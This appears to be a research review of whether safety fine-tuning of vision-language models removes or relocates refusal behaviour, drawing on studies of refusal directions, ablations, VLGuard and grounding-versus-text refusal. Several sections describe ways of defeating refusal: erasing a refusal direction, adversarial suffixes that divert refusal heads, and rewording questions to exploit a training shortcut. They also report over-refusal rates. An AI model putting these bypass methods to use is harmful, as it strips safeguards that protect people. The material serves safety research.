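# Does safety fine-tuning remove or relocate safety-relevant behaviour in multimodal language models?

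## Vision-language models, safety fine-tuning, and what counts as removal or relocation

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing front end to an existing text model, the backbone, and training the combination until it can answer questions about pictures. This training is called vision-language adaptation. Many developers then add safety fine-tuning, a further round of training that aims to make the VLM refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

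Safety fine-tuning generally raises refusal rates, but how it changes the network internally is less clear. It could delete something, such as the tendency to comply. It could also move the detection of harm to other layers, strengthen mechanisms the backbone already had, or add a refusal step just before the output. Each of these changes would raise the refusal rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires measuring the network's internals, ideally in the same VLM immediately before safety fine-tuning (the base checkpoint) and immediately after it (the safety-tuned checkpoint). A study of one checkpoint can locate the parts that refusal depends on, but it can't show that safety fine-tuning put them there.

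### From an image and a question to the first output token

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a room paired with a question about which part of it would let someone inject drugs without the staff noticing. The photograph is harmless on its own, and the harm lies in what the question asks about it.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe the usual VLM as three components in a row: a vision encoder, a projector and a text decoder. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, typically one for each small patch. The projector maps those vectors into the space in which the text decoder represents words. The text decoder then processes the resulting visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

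The decoder is a stack of layers. At every position in the sequence it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice. In slightly simplified notation from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector x_i at position i changes as follows:

u_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i (next layer) = u_i + MLP(u_i)

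The attention step runs several heads in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies in a mix of their information according to those weights. The MLP block then transforms each position separately, so only attention can move information about the photograph to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. If a VLM refuses because of what a picture shows, some heads must have carried that information forward.

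Because layers add to the residual stream, a signal written at layer 12 is still there at layer 25 unless something in between cancels it. A high value late in a layer-by-layer measurement may therefore come from a much earlier layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final prompt position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the first output token comes from that distribution. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so these probabilities help indicate whether the model will refuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, add up the probability that a model gives to the opening tokens of 17 standard refusals. This first-token refusal score measures refusal by degree without requiring a full answer.

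### What safety fine-tuning adds

A VLM that has had no safety fine-tuning still refuses a good deal. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to the backbone, whose developers have normally trained it to refuse harmful text, and they note that dedicated multimodal safety training is often slight because unsafe multimodal data is hard to collect. (Vision-language adaptation may itself damage the inherited refusal.)

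The behaviour of released VLMs fits this account. Li and colleagues tested ten of them, one checkpoint each, pairing harmful and harmless questions with different kinds of image. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of openly harmful questions whatever the image, and also when there was none. They also asked a neutral question, requesting the steps of the activity in the picture, so that any harm had to come from the image. Refusal then ranged from 10% to 93% across models for harmful pictures, and from 62% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. All ten models refused the pictures of text more often. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text comes through the image. This is only indirect evidence of inheritance, because four of the ten models are natively multimodal, rather than text models with an added vision encoder, and they behaved much the same way.

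Safety fine-tuning is meant to extend refusal to harmful requests that involve images. In the supervised version, each training example pairs an image and a harmful request with a written refusal, and training makes the words of that refusal more probable. In preference optimisation, each example has two answers to the same request, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one baseline of each type: supervised training on the VLGuard dataset and direct preference optimisation on the SPA-VL dataset.

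Refusals alone make a poor training set, because the easiest lesson to draw from them is to refuse everything. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers, to limit over-refusal. The recipe of Shayegani and colleagues gives an idea of the proportions. They wanted VLMs to refuse harmful requests for "grounding", where the output is a point or box on the image instead of a sentence. Each training mixture held:

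- 120 to 300 refusals of harmful requests
- 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples, which included answers that the base checkpoint itself had given correctly
- 1,548 ordinary localisation examples, to preserve the skill of finding objects

When they left out the harmless examples, one of the two models refused every request in a set of harmless grounding questions about people.

They also froze the vision encoder and projector and trained only the language model. A given photograph therefore enters the language model as the same vectors before and after training, so any change in how the full model handles it must arise inside the language model.

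None of these training methods specifies how the network should produce a refusal. The objective scores the output, so any internal change that makes the right words more probable will satisfy it.

### Three things that training might remove

Whether safety fine-tuning "removes" something depends on what the something is. There are at least three candidates, and the answer may differ for each.

Harm recognition is information in the activations that a request is harmful, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. There is good evidence from text models that it is separate from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. Harmful requests that the models wrongly accepted looked like other harmful requests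 at the end of the instruction, but like harmless ones at the end of the template. The activations therefore grouped requests by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. Deleting the template tokens cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-Instruct 8B from 96% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues supported this with an intervention. After harmless instructions, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, so the correct reply was no. Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to yes, while pushing them along a refusal direction left it at no. If the two directions encoded the same thing, both pushes should have had the same effect. The separation seems to vary with depth. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in late layers in the text model Llama-3.1-8B.

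The evidence for multimodal models is thinner, though it points the same way. *V-DEAL* (2026) scored how strongly the activations of six video-capable models aligned with refusal. Harmful video with a harmless question scored above harmless text, but usually below openly harmful text. The paper's interpretation is that the models recognise the risk but don't produce a strong enough refusal signal. Shayegani and colleagues found a more striking case in VisionReasoner-7B, a VLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On requests to pick out a person based on a stereotype, the base checkpoint's reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet its answer located somebody in over 99% of cases. The mismatch did not carry over to other kinds of harm. On robot-safety requests, the reasoning supported refusal only 3% of the time, so the model seems not to have recognised the problem, or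 at least did not write it down.

The next candidate is compliance, the ability and tendency to produce the harmful answer. A model that always refuses may still be able to comply. Arditi and colleagues showed this for 13 text chat models by erasing a single direction from their activations, so the models' safety training, whatever it was, had blocked compliance without removing it. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, erasing the direction reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1% and the share of answers judged safe from 97% to 15%, while general ability barely changed on most benchmarks.

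The last is attention to the words or image regions that carry the harm, which depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Arditi and colleagues studied the eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a text model. These heads normally attended to the user's instruction. When the researchers appended a string of characters optimised to defeat refusal, the heads attended to the string instead, and their contribution to refusal collapsed, even though the weights had not changed. Comparisons of attention before and after fine-tuning therefore have to use identical prompts, or researchers may mistake an effect of the input for an effect of training.

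A single training run could leave harm recognition where it was, block compliance, and shift attention from one set of heads to another. The answer to "Did training remove it?" would then be different for each of the three.

### Four outcomes and what each predicts

Researchers do not use words like "removal" and "relocation" in a fixed sense. This report uses its own working definitions, given below, to compare studies.

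- Removal: the tests applied can no longer find a signal or function anywhere in the network.
- Relocation: a function weakens at one layer, head or site and appears at another.
- Amplification in place: the same component does the same job more strongly after training.
- Added gate: training creates a new refusal step, typically late in the network, and leaves earlier processing as it was.

Three kinds of test are relevant to these. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from the activations. An activation profile plots a chosen measurement of the activations layer by layer. In an ablation, researchers switch off a component or a direction and check whether the model still refuses. A comparison of a base checkpoint with its safety-tuned successor should show roughly the following.

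| Outcome | Probes | Activation profile | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Accuracy falls to chance at every layer | Harmful and harmless requests coincide at every layer | Components that used to matter no longer do, and no others take their place |
| Relocation | Accuracy falls at the old site and rises at the new one | The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks at one layer and grows at another | The old heads or layers lose their effect and new ones gain it |
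| Amplification in place | The same layers work as before, perhaps a little better | Same shape, larger gap | The same components matter, and matter more |
| Added gate | Harm is as readable as before in early and middle layers; refusal becomes more readable late | No change until the late layers, then a new rise | Switching off the late step brings back the base checkpoint's behaviour |

The ablation column means something different when the function is compliance. If training has removed compliance, no ablation should bring the harmful answers back, so a single ablation that does is enough to show that the ability was still there. The outcomes can also occur together, for instance when a gate appears on top of an amplified signal.

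Each test can mislead in its own way. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues note that a probe trained on harmful versus safe content may just learn to detect weapons. They trained theirs to separate refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, and treated the neurons it identified only as candidates. To test a candidate, they replaced its activation with its average value on safe requests (activation patching), then compared the drop in the first-token refusal score with the effect of patching 300 control neurons.

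When researchers ablate one component, others that had been idle may take over its job, so the ablated component looks less important than it was. This is called self-repair. Li and colleagues dealt with it by searching in up to three rounds, ablating everything they had already found before each new search. Self-repair is a particular problem for claims of relocation, because a backup that becomes active after an ablation can look like a function that training has moved, even though it was already in the base checkpoint. To tell the two apart, researchers can run the same ablations on the base and fine-tuned checkpoints.

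Many ablation studies measure which components matter at only one point in training. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025), for example, ranked the attention heads of two VLMs by how much refusal depended on them, then switched off the top five. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies) on requests the models had previously refused rose by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The most important heads were mainly in the earlier layers. These results are useful evidence about which heads support refusal in those two models, but they can't show whether refusal relocated, because the study didn't measure where the important heads were before fine-tuning.

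### The refusal direction and the normalised projection

The most common activation profile in this area relies on a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues established the method for text models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted. At layer l:

r_l = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed such a vector for every layer and every template position after the instruction and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for three health benefits of yoga.

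To compare layers and checkpoints one needs a common scale. Shayegani and colleagues project each request onto the direction and normalise the result. If h_l(x) is the activation for request x at layer l, the normalised projection is

p_l(x) = (h_l(x) − mean(harmless)) · r_l / ||r_l||²

The projection is 0 for a request at the harmless mean and 1 for a request at the harmful mean. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, the harmless mean is (1, 0) and the harmful mean is (5, 0). Then r_l is (4, 0). A request at (3, 7) has a projection of (2 × 4 + 7 × 0) / 16 = 0.5, halfway between the two means. Its second coordinate, although large, does not affect the result.

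The four outcomes would look quite different on this scale. The invented profiles below illustrate this for harmful image requests at three layers of a hypothetical VLM.

| Checkpoint | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After removal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After relocation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After amplification in place | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| After an added gate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

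Relocation and an added gate both produce a rise at layer 30. They differ at layer 20, where the signal fades with relocation but remains with an added gate. Real profiles are unlikely to be this clear.

These scores need careful interpretation because their scale can change between checkpoints. If researchers recompute the direction for each checkpoint, and training has halved the distance between the two means, a request whose displacement from the harmless mean is unchanged will score twice as high as before. It is safer to also report the result using the base checkpoint's direction.

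A high projection also does not establish refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts behind r_l differ in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses them, so the direction mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also found it in the pretrained versions of four of their text models. These versions have had no chat training and do not refuse harmful requests, but their activations on such requests already align with the direction, which suggests that later training put an existing representation to a new use. Guo and colleagues define their direction as the mean for harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean for those it answered. This keeps harmfulness roughly constant and comes closer to isolating refusal, but it requires a model that answers harmful requests often enough to calculate the second mean.

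A flat profile also does not establish removal, because a signal that disappears from one direction may persist along another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions across 11 kinds of refusal in text models, and some components of refusal survived ablation.

Images add a further problem because their presence alone can register as refusal. In Gemma3 4B, D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe pictures projected strongly onto the direction derived from text. Subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, which have almost no content, separated safe from unsafe much better in this model and two others. A before-and-after study should therefore run harmless image requests through both checkpoints and measure the gap between their projections and those of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues measured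 a second shift that images cause, at right angles to their refusal direction. The larger this shift was, the more the refused and answered harmful requests overlapped. Like the 7 in the example above, it does not change the projection of any single request, so the gap misses it too.

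## Changes in refusal behaviour after safety fine-tuning

The simplest way to study safety fine-tuning is to give a VLM the same requests before and after training and compare the number of refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024), an early study of this kind, introduced VLGuard, which it describes as the first safety fine-tuning dataset for VLMs.

### VLGuard

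Zong and colleagues first measured how much vision-language adaptation weakens refusal. They put the same text questions, without images, to several vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. Vicuna-7B complied with 9.5% of the harmful questions in XSTest, a text benchmark, while LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which is built on it, complied with 26.5%. A classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's adaptation data. Retraining without them lowered the compliance rate only to 22.5%, so harmful data explains only part of the increase.

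The VLGuard training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, and roughly 3,000 questions with answers written by GPT-4. Each harmless image has one harmless question with an ordinary answer and one harmful question with a refusal. Each harmful image has one question, with an answer that explains what is wrong with the image.

The researchers used this data in two ways. In the post-hoc version, they trained a finished VLM further on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from its original training data, which gives base and safety-tuned checkpoints of the same model. In the mixed version, they added VLGuard to the adaptation data and repeated the adaptation. This produces two VLMs with different training histories, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about what safety fine-tuning does to an existing model.

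Both versions worked very well on the tests Zong and colleagues chose. After post-hoc training, the attack success rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B fell from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful questions about harmless images, and from 72.6% to 0.2% on harmful images. On FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as pictures of text, it fell from 90.4% to zero. Helpfulness scores hardly changed, which is what "almost no cost" in the title refers to. The effect also extended beyond the training examples. A model trained without any privacy-related examples still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test set.

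Two further experiments in the same paper gave less encouraging results. When the researchers replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA stopped complying with plain harmful text, but its attack success rate on harmful questions about harmless images fell only from 87.5% to 85.1%. When they trained on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples, over-refusal on XSTest's harmless questions rose from 8.8% to 58.4%. With the ordinary examples it was 19.2%, still more than double the base checkpoint's rate, although Vicuna had refused 26% of these questions before a vision encoder was attached to it.

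### A shortcut through the wording of the question

The near-zero attack success rates depended partly on how the test questions were worded. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's training questions. More than 80% of the harmless questions began with the same common question word, while another opening word appeared only in harmful questions. A model could therefore reduce its training loss by learning which opening words go with refusals, without taking the question's meaning into account.

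Chen and colleagues tested whether models had learned this by rewording test questions to begin with the "wrong" word for their type. They tried three rewrites of each harmful question and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a relevant answer. They rewrote each harmless question once. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test questions. The last two rows are for unlearning methods they proposed as alternatives to ordinary safety fine-tuning.

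| Checkpoint | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Post-hoc VLGuard | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Mixed VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The results for harmless questions are clearer evidence, because rewording made no difference to the base checkpoint but pushed over-refusal above 90% in both tuned models. The sensitivity to opening words must therefore come from the VLGuard training. The results for harmful questions are harder to interpret, because three attempts give any model more chances to comply, and the base checkpoint's attack success rate also rose. With a single rewrite, the attack success rate rose from 64.3% to 74.4% in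 the base checkpoint and from 0.2% to 25.3% in the post-hoc one. Training still had a large effect, and rewrites without the special opening word had little success. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and in models trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights.

They also masked individual words and measured the probability of refusal. The tuned model was more likely to refuse harmful questions when the opening word associated with ordinary answers was masked, and less likely to refuse harmless questions when the one associated with refusals was masked. These results show that the model used these words, though it may have used other cues too.

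The unlearning methods avoid the shortcut by not training on refusals at all. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability that the model assigns to unsafe examples, relative to the checkpoint it started from. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations instead. If h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for an unsafe example x, v is a random vector and c sets its size, RMU minimises the average of

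||h(x) − c·v||²

This pushes the activations for unsafe examples towards a meaningless point. Both methods also train on harmless examples to protect ordinary performance. Performance still dropped by roughly one or two percentage points on most of the visual question-answering tests.

Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as removing harmful knowledge, but their evidence doesn't establish that. After RMU, 94% of the responses to harmful questions were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals, whereas the VLGuard models refused nearly every time. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may be unable to retrieve it from activations that RMU has scrambled, and the attack success rate would be low in either case.

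### The same request with a different output

Shayegani and colleagues kept the image and the question the same and varied the type of output, asking for either a text answer or a grounding. They built 15,401 such pairs from three existing benchmarks. VLSU (659 pairs) covers direct harm, BBQ-V (14,578) covers stereotyping, and Asimov-2.0 (164) covers physical dangers around robots.

One study tested one checkpoint each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B. On all three benchmarks, all five refused less often when asked for a grounding than when asked for text. The average refusal rate was 62.9% for text and 19.4% for grounding on VLSU, 75.9% and 16.7% on BBQ-V, and 43.8% and 12.7% on Asimov-2.0.

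One possible explanation is that an output format made of coordinates gives the models no obvious way to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues therefore told four of the models, in the system prompt, to refuse dangerous requests and to return dummy coordinates when they did. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on VLSU grounding requests rose from 9.7% to 39.5%, still far below its rate on the text versions. It also refused 43.7% of harmless text questions, up from none.

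Fine-tuning the language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the versions that learned to refuse in plain text refused harmful requests.

| Benchmark and output | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after | VisionReasoner-7B before | VisionReasoner-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU, text | 78.0% | 92.9% | 41.0% | 94.8% |
| VLSU, grounding | 9.7% | 96.5% | 3.9% | 97.4% |
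| BBQ-V, text | 88.8% | 93.0% | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| BBQ-V, grounding | 15.0% | 92.8% | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| Asimov-2.0, text | 45.7% | 79.9% | 20.1% | 89.0% |
| Asimov-2.0, grounding | 4.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

The Asimov-2.0 results are the most interesting because the training data contained nothing about robot safety. The improvement was uneven. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% of grounding requests that would endanger a person, but only 59% of those that would damage the robot and 64% of those that would damage property.

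These figures rely heavily on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which converted the benchmarks into matched requests, judged every answer, and was also one of the five models under test. It counted an empty output or a box around something clearly irrelevant as a refusal, so a model that had lost the ability to locate objects would look very safe. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.5% before training and 65.4% after on PointArena, a test of ordinary pointing.

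### Over-refusal

Shayegani and colleagues' tuned models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to the training data. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test because its requests are less familiar. It contains 300 harmless questions about images that might lead a cautious model to refuse. In some, the image shows something that only looks dangerous, such as a replica dinosaur in an exhibition. In others, the image depicts harm in order to condemn it, as in a poster against domestic violence. The rest have an innocent reading and an unlikely sinister one. For example, a model may misread a question about a picture of a girl holding a parrot as being about putting the girl in a cage. Human reviewers thought that 9% of the questions could not be answered without harmful content, so refusing a small share of them isn't necessarily a fault.

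On MOSSBench, fine-tuning raised over-refusal from 15.3% to 24.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 2.3% to 13.0% in VisionReasoner-7B. Refusal of the benchmark's harmful counterpart questions also rose, from 73.8% to 85.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.0% to 80.3% in VisionReasoner-7B. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless questions barely changed for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 58.5 to 60.5 points, so training mostly made the model more likely to refuse these questions, harmful or not. VisionReasoner-7B's gap widened from 45.7 to 67.3 points, so it got better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

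Shayegani and colleagues call the increase modest and point out that a model trained on VLGuard refused 95.0% of MOSSBench's harmless questions. That figure comes from *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and is only loosely comparable. They fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers and had an over-refusal rate of 21.0% before training. They also used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini.

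The VLGuard training also seems to have damaged this model more broadly. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 91.9% to 5.6%. Rong and colleagues attribute such losses to the model abandoning the required answer format and overfitting to safety data. Their description of the training does not mention the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues mixed in, and leaving these out would make both problems worse. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about one point on ScienceQA after VLGuard training. The 95.0% is therefore better read as a warning about one training run than as the usual effect of VLGuard.

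Rong and colleagues' own method did not increase over-refusal. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly labelling the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then for acting on the label. Over-refusal on MOSSBench went from 21.0% to 20.0%, while the average safety score on three sets of jailbreak tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100. Much of the training data came from VLGuard, relabelled and filtered, so training on such material does not inevitably increase over-refusal.

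### Which training examples made the difference

Shayegani and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-VL-8B several times from the same base checkpoint with the same settings, changing only the data. The table shows four of these runs. Every run included the same ordinary localisation examples.

| Safety data in training | Refusal examples | VLSU text refusal | VLSU grounding refusal | MOSSBench over-refusal |
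|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base checkpoint) | None | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Full mixture | 20 text, 100 grounding | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |
| Text form only | 20 text | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| Grounding form only | 100 grounding | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| Stereotyping only | 50 grounding | 81.5% | 78.5% | 26.3% |

After fine-tuning on safety data in text form only, the model refused more harmful text requests but fewer harmful grounding requests. Grounding refusal also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 15.0% to zero on BBQ-V and from 4.9% to 3.0% on Asimov-2.0. After fine-tuning on safety data in grounding form only, both kinds of refusal rose. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that refusal learned in text does not carry over to grounding. They suggest that this caused the original gap between text and grounding refusal, since developers usually teach refusal through text and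 grounding through coordinates.

The text-only run had 20 refusals and the grounding-only run had 100, so the failure to transfer might be due to the amount of data. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise text refusal, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show what 100 text refusals would have done to grounding refusal. The run on stereotyping data adds a little evidence, as 50 grounding refusals about stereotypes raised grounding refusal on VLSU, which tests a different kind of harm, to 78.5%. The form of the examples thus seems to matter a good deal, though a run with equal numbers of text and grounding refusals would be more convincing.

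The fall from 9.7% to 1.8% is harder to interpret. The only grounding examples left in the text-only run's training data were ordinary localisation requests, all answered with coordinates. These alone could have taught the model always to produce a box. No run used the localisation examples without any safety data, so it isn't possible to say whether the text refusals contributed.

The transfer from grounding to text also looks less impressive given the model's over-refusal. The grounding-only run had no harmless text examples, and the model refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless questions afterward, so some of its extra text refusals probably reflect a general tendency to refuse. In the stereotyping run, which did include harmless text examples, text refusal rose only slightly on VLSU and fell from 88.8% to 83.2% on BBQ-V.

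Better evidence for this transfer comes from another version of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to refuse grounding requests with an explanation and dummy coordinates. Its training data included 300 grounding refusals and 1,000 harmless text examples, but no text refusals. Its text refusal rate still rose on all three benchmarks, with the largest increase on Asimov-2.0, from 45.7% to 88.4%. Its over-refusal rate on MOSSBench was 27.0%.

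### Reading the four outcomes from behaviour

Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the four outcomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a VLM gives each request a harm score at some middle layer, and a late layer triggers a refusal whenever the score is above 0.8. Three requests score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the model refuses only the last. If training doubles the scores to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, the model refuses the last two. If training instead leaves the scores unchanged and adds a late step that refuses anything above 0.4, the model also refuses the last two. The first change is amplification in place and the second is an added gate, but both produce the same refusals for every request. Refusal rates can't reveal relocation either, since the model could compute the same scores at a different layer and give the same answers.

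The gap between text and grounding is open to more than one reading for the same reason. The base checkpoint might compute a weaker refusal signal when a prompt asks for coordinates, in which case training could have strengthened it. Or the signal might have been there all along without affecting the coordinates, in which case training could have added the missing connection. (The activation measurements by Shayegani and colleagues bear on this.)

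Even a 100% refusal rate can be misleading. In one ablation, Shayegani and colleagues removed every training example that was answered with coordinates. The resulting model largely stopped producing boxes for any request, so it "refused" every harmful grounding request on VLSU but also every harmless one, and its PointArena score fell from 65.5% to 6.7%.

Behavioural evidence makes removal less likely for at least some of what training might remove. The tuned LLaVA models that had refused nearly every harmful question answered about half of them when the wording changed, so VLGuard training had not removed compliance. The exact share is uncertain because Chen and colleagues counted any relevant answer as a success, including some that may have been harmless. Shayegani and colleagues did not attack their tuned checkpoints in this way, so the question remains open for Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B.

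The results are also hard to reconcile with complete removal of harm recognition. The tuned Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96.5% of harmful grounding requests on VLSU and 3.7% of harmless ones, so it must have had some information that distinguished them. *Safety Mirage* shows, however, that we can't assume this information was about harm, because some of it could have been wording that happened to differ between the two sets.

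Fine-tuning on only 120 refusals changed Qwen3-VL-8B's behaviour across three kinds of harm, one of which was absent from the training data. It seems unlikely that the model learned to recognise so many dangers from so few examples. More probably, it learned to make better use of recognition that the base checkpoint already had. That would fit amplification or an added gate, and it would also fit relocation if the existing recognition now reaches the output by a different route.

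## Layer-by-layer activations before and after safety fine-tuning

Before safety fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B refused far more harmful requests when the answer was text than when it was a box on the image. Refusal rates couldn't show whether grounding requests produced a weak refusal signal or a strong one that failed to affect the box coordinates. To find out, Shayegani and colleagues measured activations in both VLMs before and after fine-tuning.

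### Movement along the refusal direction

They took the residual-stream activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They computed the refusal direction from two sets of text-only prompts, harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the image requests at every layer by their normalised projection onto this direction, where 0 is the harmless mean and 1 is the harmful mean. Text prompts can serve as a reference for image requests because the last prompt token passes through the same text decoder in both cases.

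The main illustration is a set of scatter plots for VisionReasoner-7B at layer 20, using requests from VLSU. The axes are the top two principal components of the reference prompts, the directions along which those prompts vary most. In the base checkpoint, harmful grounding requests sit close to the harmless reference prompts, while the text versions of the same requests spread further towards the harmful reference prompts. After fine-tuning, both versions lie nearer the harmful reference prompts, and the grounding requests have shifted more. Harmless requests remain near the harmless reference prompts.

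The table gives average scores for grounding requests over roughly the upper half of each network (layers 15–27 in VisionReasoner-7B and 19–35 in Qwen3-VL-8B). The "plain" checkpoints learned to refuse in ordinary text, and the "placeholder" checkpoints learned to refuse with an explanation and dummy coordinates. The last column is the difference between the two averages.

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Gap |
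|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B, base | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, plain | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, placeholder | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, base | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, placeholder | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Harmful requests rose by at least 0.27 in every case, and harmless ones by at most 0.10. The gap is approximate because the harmful average covers three benchmarks and the harmless average covers two, as there were no harmless robot-safety requests. Still, a general drift of all image requests towards refusal could not have widened the gap this much.

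The low base scores favour the weak-signal explanation of the difference between text and grounding. The base checkpoints barely distinguished harmful grounding requests from harmless ones on this scale at the end of the prompt.

Plots of every layer show that the larger shift for grounding begins in the middle layers and persists through the upper ones. This doesn't fit well with a gate confined to the last few layers, which would have left the middle layers unchanged. Relocation would require the signal to weaken at some layer, and Shayegani and colleagues describe no such layer. Amplification in place describes Qwen3-VL-8B reasonably well, since its base checkpoint already had a small gap. VisionReasoner-7B had almost no gap on this axis to amplify, so training may instead have linked harm recognition along some other direction to the refusal direction, somewhere around the middle of the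 network.

Activations at the last prompt token may not capture refusal fully in VisionReasoner-7B, however, because the model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, and a refusal may form only during that reasoning. The plain checkpoint skips the reasoning and refuses immediately, so part of its rise to 0.49 may reflect an earlier refusal rather than a stronger underlying signal. The placeholder checkpoint, which still reasons first, rose only to 0.37.

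A higher score also doesn't always mean more refusals. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the placeholder checkpoint scored lower than the plain one but refused more harmful grounding requests, 93.5% against 86.1% on average across the three benchmarks. The placeholder checkpoint's refusals keep the usual coordinate format, so they don't open with a phrase such as "I cannot", which may explain its lower score.

### A moved activation or a moved axis

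These scores are comparable across checkpoints only if 0 and 1 mean the same thing before and after training, and they may not. Shayegani and colleagues fitted the principal components separately for each checkpoint, so positions in different scatter plots can't be compared exactly. They also refer to "each model's refusal direction", which suggests that they recomputed the direction for each checkpoint, although they don't say so.

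If they did, a higher score could have two quite different causes. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The harmless mean is (0, 0) in both checkpoints, but training moves the harmful mean from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The old refusal axis is therefore horizontal and the new one is vertical. Now take a harmful image request with an activation of (0.2, 0.9), which training leaves exactly where it was:

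- on the old axis it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2
- on the new axis it scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The score has more than quadrupled because the model has changed how it represents the openly harmful text prompts that define the axis. It still represents the request the same way.

Harmless controls don't rule this out. A harmless image request at (0.1, 0.1) would score 0.1 on either axis, so scores would rise steeply for harmful requests and stay the same for harmless ones, much as in the table above, even if no image request had moved. This requires that the base checkpoint already separated harmful from harmless image requests along a direction that the old axis missed. The controls are still useful because they rule out an axis that simply turned towards whatever all image requests have in common.

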